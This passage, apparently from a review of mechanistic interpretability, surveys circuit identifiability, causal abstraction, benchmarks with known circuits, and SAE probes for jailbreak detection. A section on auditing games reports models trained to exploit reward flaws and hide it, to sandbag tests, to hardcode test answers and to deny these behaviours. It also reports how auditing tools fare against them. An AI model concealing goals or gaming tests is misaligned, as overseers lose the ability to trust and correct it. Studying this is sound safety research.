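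inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation experiment on 23 models, asking how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, it falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs goes up:

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
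|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The original result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also looks less striking when the model's shared expert is included. This expert is always on, unlike the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, their method kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A more efficient choice of neurons reduced this to 12%, which is still a small share, so the basic finding holds. But for someone who wants to read the computation, the number of neurons matters more than the share, and 286,000 neurons for one token is a lot to read.

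### From readable neurons to an algorithm

Even a correct label for every neuron would give us only a list of parts, not the algorithm. Suppose we found a neuron in our agreement model that fires after plural subjects and raises the score of "bark". We still wouldn't know how the model identified "dogs" as the subject, which depends partly on the attention heads, and those are not made of neurons. To recover the algorithm, we would have to trace the connections, show that they account for the model's output, and check that they also do so on sentences we had not used to find them.

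Researchers have begun to trace the connections between neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and developed a method for tracing circuits directly between neurons. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice. Keeping all of a model's abilities intact would take far more neurons, because this circuit only has to handle one narrow task. The result shows that the model uses these neurons for the task and gives reverse engineers a manageable set to study, but it doesn't fully explain how the model normally makes the choice.

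testingthewaters suggests testing the neuron descriptions on harder material than ordinary documents, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and prompts written to get round a model's safety training. A simple standard for any of these tests would be whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

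## Mathematical limits on recovering a single algorithm

Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two short programs for it:

- "Not both": (a or b) and not (a and b)
- "Only one": (a and not b) or (b and not a)

They always give the same answer, but they work out different things on the way:

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | XOR |
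|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network has learned XOR. A reverse engineer can't tell from its outputs which program it runs, so she would look inside for neurons that track "a or b", which would suggest one program, or "a and not b", which would suggest another. She is assuming that the program is identifiable, which in statistics means that the available evidence fits only one explanation.

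### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They searched the network for circuits that could do the task alone, then looked for logic gates (such as "and" and "or") that could describe each neuron. They also started from the two programs above and looked for neurons that could represent each program's intermediate steps.

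| What they looked for | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Gives the right answers with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Gate labels for those circuits | Each neuron's activations separate the gate's 0s from its 1s | 45,543 |
| Neurons for the steps of a program | Interventions on the neurons and on the program have the same effects | 159 |

The 159 included matches for both programs. By this test, the same network ran "not both" perfectly and also ran "only one" perfectly.

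The number of gate labels is so large partly because the test is lenient. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, a and b, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count activations above 0.5 as true, the neuron computes "a or b", but if we count only those above 1.5, it computes "a and b". Both labels fit the activations, and the choice affects which labels will fit later neurons.

The intervention test is stricter. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 programs up to a certain length, and only four passed. All four use "a or b" and "a and b", and two of them are the same program with 0 and 1 swapped at some steps. The "only one" method failed. The test therefore narrowed the candidates to one basic method for this network, though it couldn't determine which of two neurons computed "a or b". The circuit search on the same network produced 114,230 interpretations.

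Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with programs. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped after four gates. These networks are all tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model to check whether the pattern continues.

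Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers can either judge explanations by how well they help people predict and control a network, without expecting a unique one, or adopt stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

### Redundant pathways

One reason a network can have so many explanations is that it may compute the same thing twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues that interpretability findings need better statistics, gives a simple example. A network copies its input x, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs "A or B", which always equals x.

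Suppose two neurons in a network, A and B, are interchangeable. If a researcher sets B to zero, A still gives the right output, so A alone passes the usual test for a circuit. B alone passes too, and so do A and B together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair, but nothing about the network could break the tie between A and B.

The researcher can solve the problem by instead setting one neuron to 1 when x is 0. If the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but someone who thought that only B mattered would predict 0. Someone who thought that only A mattered would make the same mistake if the researcher set B to 1. Only the account that includes both neurons predicts every result.

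So we sometimes fail to find a unique explanation because of the experiment rather than the network. In this example we know which interventions to try. But in a large model, one pathway may substitute for another only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that would reveal this is an unsolved problem.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a more systematic way to compare a network with a program. The program matches the network if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a version of this criterion as a definition of what it means for a system to implement a program.

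The usual test is a form of activation patching. A researcher chooses a variable in the program and the part of the network that supposedly stands for it. She then takes two inputs, runs both systems on one of them, and replaces the chosen part with its value from the other. Her score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = swaps after which network and program give the same output / all swaps tried

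For example, suppose a program computes XOR as "a or b" AND "not both". It outputs 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). But if we run it on (0, 0) and replace the value of "a or b" with its value from (1, 1), which is 1, the program outputs 1. If some group of neurons represents "a or b", patching it in the same way should make the network output 1 too. This is a demanding prediction because neither input normally produces that output.

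Whether a network implements a program also depends on which parts of the network researchers allow the program's variables to map to. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to take two pairs of objects and output true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious program compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. No separate groups of neurons represented the two comparisons, but when researchers rotated the space of activations, they found directions that did, and the program matched. The rotation changed whether the program matched even though it seems harmless, since a feature may be a direction rather than a neuron.

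### Matching any program to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every reversible map, we can match any network that does a task to almost any program for that task. The idea is roughly this:

1. Different inputs produce different activations, so a powerful enough map can work out the input from the activations.
2. The map can then run the program on that input itself and store each of the program's variables separately.
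3. When a researcher swaps one of these variables, the map can work out what the program would now output and choose activations that make the network output the same thing.

The proof assumes that no two inputs have the same activations at any layer, that every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output, and that the network has room for the program's variables. These conditions are plausible for many real networks. When they hold, a perfect match is not evidence of how the network does the task, because the map may be performing the computation.

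Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can learn such maps in practice. For the indirect-object task, they used a simple program that checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a nonlinear map, its IIA was 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a small network for the task with two pairs of objects, the comparisons seemed to become hard to find by the third layer with linear maps, but seemed to be present in every layer with nonlinear maps.

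Over-powerful probes have the same problem. An MLP probe can learn arbitrary part-of-speech tags because the activations identify the word, and a nonlinear map can likewise imitate an arbitrary program because the activations identify the input. Interventions were supposed to avoid this problem by testing what the network uses, but they can't avoid it if a trained map determines what each intervention changes. Pimentel, who made the information-theoretic objection to probing, also co-wrote this paper.

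One reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. This is reasonable because a transformer's layers also read from the residual stream by multiplying it by weights. In Sutter and colleagues' language-model experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability, as they should if the measure is sensible. But linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may also have learned part of it themselves.

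Restricting the maps to linear ones also assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. They knew of no large pretrained language model that had been found to store a program's variable that way. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default, but a network may still run the program even if researchers find no linear match.

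Testing a map on new inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its IIA was low. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on other inputs. A simple map that still works on unfamiliar inputs is much better evidence than a high score alone.

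### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even if researchers agreed on what counts as a match, they would still have to find one. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, which is too many to test. Finding the best subset therefore depends on whether a method exists that can identify it without testing them all.

Recovering a network's algorithm from its circuits appears to be intractable in general. Adolfi and van Rooij proved in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023) that understanding a system through its circuits would remain computationally intractable even if all the practical obstacles disappeared, and that approximate answers are intractable too. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham showed that even basic versions of circuit discovery,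 such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces what an ordinary multilayer perceptron does, are infeasible in general.

These are worst-case results. Given standard assumptions about computation, they show that no fast method works on every possible network, but they don't establish that the networks people train are among the hard ones. Engineers routinely solve scheduling problems that are hard in the same sense, because real timetables have structure that the worst cases lack. Training might give networks helpful structure too, and developers can encourage it, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero.

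These results mean that a fast method may find a small circuit but usually can't show that no smaller one exists. If it finds nothing, a circuit may still exist. A circuit that has been found can still be useful, because checking how well it reproduces the model on a sample of inputs takes fairly little compute.

### Circuits as estimates from data

A circuit found in a language model also depends on the examples used to find it. Most automated methods patch each connection on each example and score it by how much the output changes. Researchers then average each connection's scores over all the examples and keep the connections with the largest average effects.

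*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examined how stable this procedure is. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across examples was often about half the average. Researchers normally approximate these scores because computing them exactly is slow, and with a common approximation the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

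They then repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing examples at random so that some were repeated and others left out. They measured the similarity between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56. Two circuits with 20 connections each would have to share about 14 to reach that level. Similarity was higher, about 0.8, when they used newly generated datasets or reworded the prompts. Resampling may be an unusually harsh test because each version leaves out over a third of the original examples on average.

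Choices about method mattered even more. In one case, two versions of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a Llama 3.2 model, with only three connections in common. Yet the two circuits matched the model about equally well, each differing from its output on roughly 20% of inputs. A researcher who ran only one version would have had no reason to suspect that the other circuit existed.

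This instability doesn't prove that there is no single correct circuit, because some of it may be noise that better methods or more data would remove. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports this with an improved method that substantially reduces the variation from resampling. But it attributes the variation from rewording to the model itself, because different sentence templates tend to activate different circuits. If so, a single task may have many circuits, each for a different way of writing the prompt.

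### Findings in networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Activity in small regions seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested a huge number of regions without correcting for chance matches.

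A network with random weights is the equivalent of the salmon, since it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and those on the real BERT had no statistically significant advantage at any layer. Probes can work on random networks because random layers scramble the words of a review but don't erase them, so a probe can still learn that some words are more common in positive reviews.

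Reverse engineering has similar problems. Researchers have found apparently interpretable SAE features in random transformers. Méloux and colleagues found several valid explanations for random, untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

The proposed remedy is to use random networks as a null hypothesis, which is what we would expect to see if the network had learned nothing relevant. A researcher applies her method to the real network and to B random ones, and calculates

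p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. She can also randomise only part of the network to answer a narrower question. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model. The model's word vectors already explained about 45% of the variation, so the comparison networks kept those vectors and had random weights everywhere else. The real model did better than them in its last layers, which suggests that it had added some geographical information to what was in the word vectors.

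But a low p-value doesn't make an explanation unique. For example, neuron A alone and neuron B alone might both beat every random network. The paper therefore also recommends that researchers state how uncertain a finding is and report all explanations that fit equally well.

### Probes and circuits in one framework

If researchers accept this remedy, probes and circuits begin to look like the same sort of thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a simplified model of the network, which we judge by its average error on some set of questions:

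| Method | Allowed explanations | Question about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Simple classifiers | What label goes with these activations? |
| Circuit discovery | Parts of the network | What is the output if we ablate everything else? |
| Causal abstraction | Programs, with maps to the network | What is the output after this swap? |

On this view, reverse engineering is itself statistical, because a circuit found from a sample of prompts is an estimate, like a probe's accuracy, and needs the same controls. The methods still differ in what they can establish. Only the last two involve interventions, so a probe stays on the lowest rung of the ladder even if it passes every statistical test.

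The comparison also doesn't cover all reverse engineering. Nanda and colleagues could check their account of modular addition on all 12,769 possible inputs, and a proof from the weights doesn't depend on a sample. These cases contrast most clearly with statistical probing, but so far they involve only small networks.

### Whether several descriptions can be true

A pluralist would say that searching for a single algorithm is a mistake. Williams and colleagues, for example, reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. They think researchers should choose a level of description that suits their question, as biologists do, and judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the network's behavior.

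This works well for descriptions at different levels. Someone can correctly describe a network as computing XOR, as running "not both", or as multiplying particular weights. It also handles differences in notation, such as two programs that differ only in what they call 0 and 1. The same situation arises in ordinary decompilation, where many source programs produce the same binary and engineers can use any correct one.

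But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose. In the network with two copies of its input, "only A matters" and "only B matters" can't both be true. Each predicts the normal output but is wrong about some intervention. Pluralism doesn't justify accepting both, and the right explanation in this case is a third one that includes both neurons.

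The view of networks as programs therefore still holds in a weaker form. A network's weights need not encode a single program, but at a given level some programs correctly predict the network's behaviour under interventions and others don't. Reverse engineers can aim for any program that predicts it correctly, as long as they say which inputs and interventions they have tested. If two programs pass all those tests but predict different outputs for a new input, a researcher who needs to know the network's output for that input still has to find out which program is right.

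## Tests on systems whose workings are known in advance

Researchers usually can't look up what a trained network computes, so when two explanations pass the same tests, they can't tell whether either is wrong. They can check an explanation if somebody designed the system, or if they built a particular algorithm or behavior into the network themselves. Because the workings of such systems are already known, experiments on them test the methods used to explain them.

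### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, or switches, which allowed them to simulate it exactly. Jonas and Kording started up three games on the simulated chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

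Electrical engineering students learn a good explanation of how this chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, which might add them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors.

Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn, much as interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors kept all the games from starting, and disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 were each necessary for only one of the games, so a neuroscientist might have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. But those transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, such as helping to add two digits.

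The correlational methods had similar trouble. Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording showed as examples had no direct role in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of which closely followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real and important variables, but someone who had found them would still know little about how the chip processes information.

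A third method tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helps predict activity in another. It correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But for Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

Many of these findings were true. The 186 transistors were necessary for one game, which is a claim on the second rung of the ladder, but this does not show what the transistors do. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had made the same point with a story about a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged with a hammer. She finds that the ones with faulty video all have damage to the video card, so she knows where the function is but not how it works.

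One can object that the test was unfair because starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording accept that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also say that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Interpretability researchers often isolate a task, as with the sentences about Mary and John, and often begin with a hypothesis. A chip also differs from a brain, though some of the differences make it easier to study. It is small and deterministic, and researchers can record or change any part of it.

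A neural network shares these last two advantages, but training may not divide it into modules with separate jobs, as the chip's designers divided the chip. The study also shows the limits of complete access, since the full wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip perfectly but not to explain it. Likewise, having a network's weights is enough to run the network but not to explain it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, followed up the lesion study with a tiny network that plays Space Invaders. In single ablations, removing one neuron and all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score, yet removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection.

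They then ablated parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

value of part i = average of (score with i − score without i)

A Shapley value averages a part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts. In the network that outputs "A or B", for example, ablating either neuron alone has no effect. But A contributes 1 when B is missing and 0 when B is present, so its Shapley value is ½, and so is B's. In the game-playing network, the neuron that had seemed unimportant ranked as the most influential. Nobody had planted an algorithm in this network, so the ranking can't be checked against a known answer, but it does show how misleading single ablations can be. Shapley values measure how much each part contributes but don't identify what it computes.

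### Transformers compiled from programs

Researchers can test interpretability methods on a transformer whose algorithm they wrote themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs in RASP, the language Huang and colleagues later used for decompiling, into transformer weights. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own entries in the residual stream. MLPs carry out operations on a single position, and attention heads carry out operations that gather information from other positions.

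One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the string "xacx", its variables are:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the compiled network, an MLP computes the first row of numbers and an attention head averages them to get the second row. The residual stream has 14 entries, each with a known meaning, so a researcher can check any claim about the network against the program.

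Lindner and colleagues suggested testing probes this way, and the example shows what such a test could reveal. The program treats "a" and "c" identically, since neither is "x". But the entries that identify the letters stay in the residual stream to the end, so a linear probe could tell "a" from "c" perfectly at every layer. A probe for "x" would also work perfectly before the MLP had computed anything, because the input already identifies the letter. Both probes would really detect the letters, but their accuracy would not show what information the network uses or where it computes it.

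However, compiled networks are unusually easy to read because most of their weights are zero and their variables never overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream. The network in the example still worked when its residual stream was compressed from 14 entries to six. With eight entries, it dropped the letters it didn't need and stored some of the less important variables in overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

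A compressed network for sorting numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its activations no longer matched those of the original. The original had a separate entry for each position a number might move to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Even this limited training had changed the network enough that the written program no longer described exactly how it worked.

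### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to get realistic weights without losing the answer. They trained 86 small transformers, most of them based on compiled programs, and decided in advance which heads and MLPs would carry out each step. The training minimised a loss with three terms:

loss = L_answer + L_swap + λ L_other

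L_answer penalises wrong answers. L_swap penalises any difference between the program's output and the network's after a swap of the kind used in causal abstraction. With only these two terms, parts outside the intended circuit could still affect the answer, so L_other penalises any change in the output when one of those parts is patched.

Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. They scored each method by how well it ranked the circuit's connections above the others. ACDC, which patches connections and discards those that have little effect, did clearly better than a method that learns which heads and MLPs to keep. An earlier comparison had found little difference between the two, but it relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which might have been wrong.

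Attribution patching, a faster method that uses derivatives to estimate the effect of each patch, did poorly. A version that averages the derivatives over several steps between the two activations was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

This ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the derivatives in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained them until every swap gave the right result. Small derivatives would handicap methods that rely on them, even if those methods worked well on ordinary networks. The networks were much closer to naturally trained ones than compiled networks are, both in their weights and in the results of circuit-finding, but each is tiny and does only one task.

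Gupta and colleagues suggest that the intended circuits may not be entirely correct either. When they replaced the parts outside the circuit with their average values, the output didn't change, but when they set those parts to zero, it sometimes did. However, zeroing is widely considered an unreliable kind of ablation.

### Scores with and without an answer key

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, used one network with a known circuit alongside several ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, they had to judge circuits by faithfulness:

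f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

Here m is the difference between the scores of two possible answers, and "empty" means everything has been ablated. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for the empty one, then f is 0.75. They calculated f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measured how far f was from 1 overall.

Both columns below are for the indirect-object task. In the first, guessing would score 0.5 on average, and 1 is perfect. In the second, lower is better.

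| Method | Ranking of connections, known circuit | Distance from full faithfulness, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 |

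Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but worse than guessing on the network with the known circuit. Using average values scored poorly on GPT-2 but was the second-best way to find the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of this. They also point out that it tests each connection alone, and several connections together may have a different effect. Because the two networks differ and only one has a known circuit, we can't conclude that faithfulness ranks methods wrongly. But finding very faithful circuits in an ordinary model isn't enough to show that a method finds the right ones.

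The benchmark's other half asks where a model stores a variable from a proposed program, such as the digit carried in an addition. Researchers choose some part of an activation to swap and measure its interchange intervention accuracy. These are the average percentages across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B:

| What researchers swapped | Position of the right answer, multiple-choice science | Carried digit | Country of a city |
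|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to match the program | 74 | 54 | 58 |
| Selected entries of the activation | 69 | 47 | 53 |
| Selected SAE features | 55 | 38 | 50 |
| The whole activation | 47 | 35 | 47 |

SAE features did worse than the plain entries of the activation vector. Mueller and colleagues call these entries "neurons", but most belong to the residual stream, so the result is weak evidence about Cammarata's MLP neurons. Trained directions did best, as one would expect, since only they were fitted to the program.

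For Llama's addition, the benchmark can only test methods against a hypothesis about how the model adds, because the true mechanism isn't known. All the methods did badly at finding the carried digit, but Llama may not carry digits. If it adds by combining many rough rules, as Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found, even a perfect method should fail this test because there is no carried digit to find.

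Other researchers later competed to improve on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Nonlinear methods substantially improved the scores for locating variables. Models may store some variables nonlinearly, but given Sutter and colleagues' proof, a higher score could also mean that the map itself has learned the task. The benchmark partly guards against this by scoring entries on hidden test data, which for the indirect-object task includes names that never appear in the public data.

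### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can also plant something much less precise than a circuit, such as a bad habit or a hidden goal, and see whether other people find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high reward by exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming on tests.

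These games test investigations realistically, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and no team can play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and made 56 models for it to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests.

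They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models trained on conversations that demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Since the models often confessed when asked, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them not to. They did this either by giving them examples of evasive answers or by a method that penalised confessions as well, which worked better. The agent could always chat with a model, and it usually had one further tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. They ran it 16 times for each model and tool:

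| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper, the three best tools were no better than ordinary chat, because the agent seldom used them well. The agent never tried the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

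The five tools that used the model's internals were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and a method that reads word predictions from a middle layer. Their value depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, but hardly changed it on the equivalent models trained on conversations. When the training had also penalised confessions, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

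In one case, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent found it in one of 16 runs on a model trained on documents. SAEs raised this to eight because they showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent something to ask about. Activation oracles raised it to 14, but two of the tools that only prompted the model raised it to 15.

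Internal evidence didn't help if the agent couldn't interpret it. For the model that hardcoded answers to tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty was actively harmful because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

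The results suggest that access to a model's internals does not give an easy advantage in such a comparison. They are weaker evidence about what internals could reveal, because the SAEs and oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the helper could write new prompts in response to the agent's hints. The generic prompts might never have activated one of the behaviours, which was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools found it, but having the model write the user's messages revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model, because the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

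The comparison also didn't test reverse engineering against probing. None of the tools recovered an algorithm, and the agent only had to name a behaviour, which it may be able to do just by asking good questions. To test reverse engineering, the agent would have to do something else, such as identify what triggers the behaviour or predict which unseen inputs will produce it.

### What carries over to ordinary models

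Some of these results don't depend on how realistic the system is. The "Donkey Kong transistor" and the probe that distinguishes "a" from "c" are each a counterexample to a way of reasoning, and that reasoning is no more reliable in a larger network.

There is little reason to expect the tools' success rates and rankings to hold for behaviour that nobody planted, because they changed so much between two ways of planting the same behaviours. Having the model continue raw text worked in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, which are themselves raw text. On models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that training a model for one narrow purpose can leave unusually clear traces in its activations, so hidden goals that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

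Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar". That is sensible for a method that passes, but one that fails may still be useful, because the failure might come from a property of the test network, such as the tiny derivatives in Gupta and colleagues' networks.

The tests for circuits are also limited to programs that a person can write down, because researchers need to know the right answer in advance. Language models often work by making some words more likely and others less likely, which RASP can't express, and they may combine hundreds of overlapping rules. A method could therefore recover every planted program and still fail on an ordinary model. Critics of reverse engineering doubt that ordinary models contain programs of this kind at all.

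## Comparisons on practical tasks and use on deployed models

Researchers can also test a method without knowing how a model works, by comparing the method with simpler ones on a practical task. Most published comparisons compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with probes or ordinary prompting. They test the units into which many reverse engineers hoped to decompile models, but not decompilation as a whole, because SAEs don't recover an algorithm. If those units match the concepts a model uses, they should be useful for detecting or changing those concepts.

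### Detecting a known concept

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test in which they had expected SAEs to outperform ordinary linear probes. The task was to detect whether a user's request had a harmful purpose, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion weights. A linear probe can pick up any pattern in its training examples, including accidental ones. The researchers thought a probe limited to a few readable SAE features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, and so would work better on unfamiliar requests.

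The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included a "jailbreak", which is wording meant to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, which included new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

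They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and just over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

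SAEs lose some of the information the probe needs. Training linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, instead of the activations themselves, lowered the score by 0.002 on new prompts of a familiar kind and by 0.048 on unfamiliar kinds. Testing only on familiar kinds of prompts can therefore miss most of the loss.

The original reasoning may also have been wrong. Harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simpler concepts, so even a perfect dictionary might need many features to represent it. Accidental patterns can have SAE features too, so a probe with fewer features may still rely on them. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct. The linear probe was also so close to perfect that no other method could have beaten it by much.

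Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE probes offer an advantage across 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or telling whether an athlete plays basketball. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score will produce some wins by luck. To avoid this, they used validation data, separate from the final test, to pick the best of five standard kinds of classifier. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes as a further option and checked whether the test results improved.

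With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples or making one answer as rare as 5% of the data. The practitioner would then have chosen SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but still gained nothing on average. When the researchers mislabeled up to half of the training examples, SAE probes again had no overall advantage over ordinary logistic regression.

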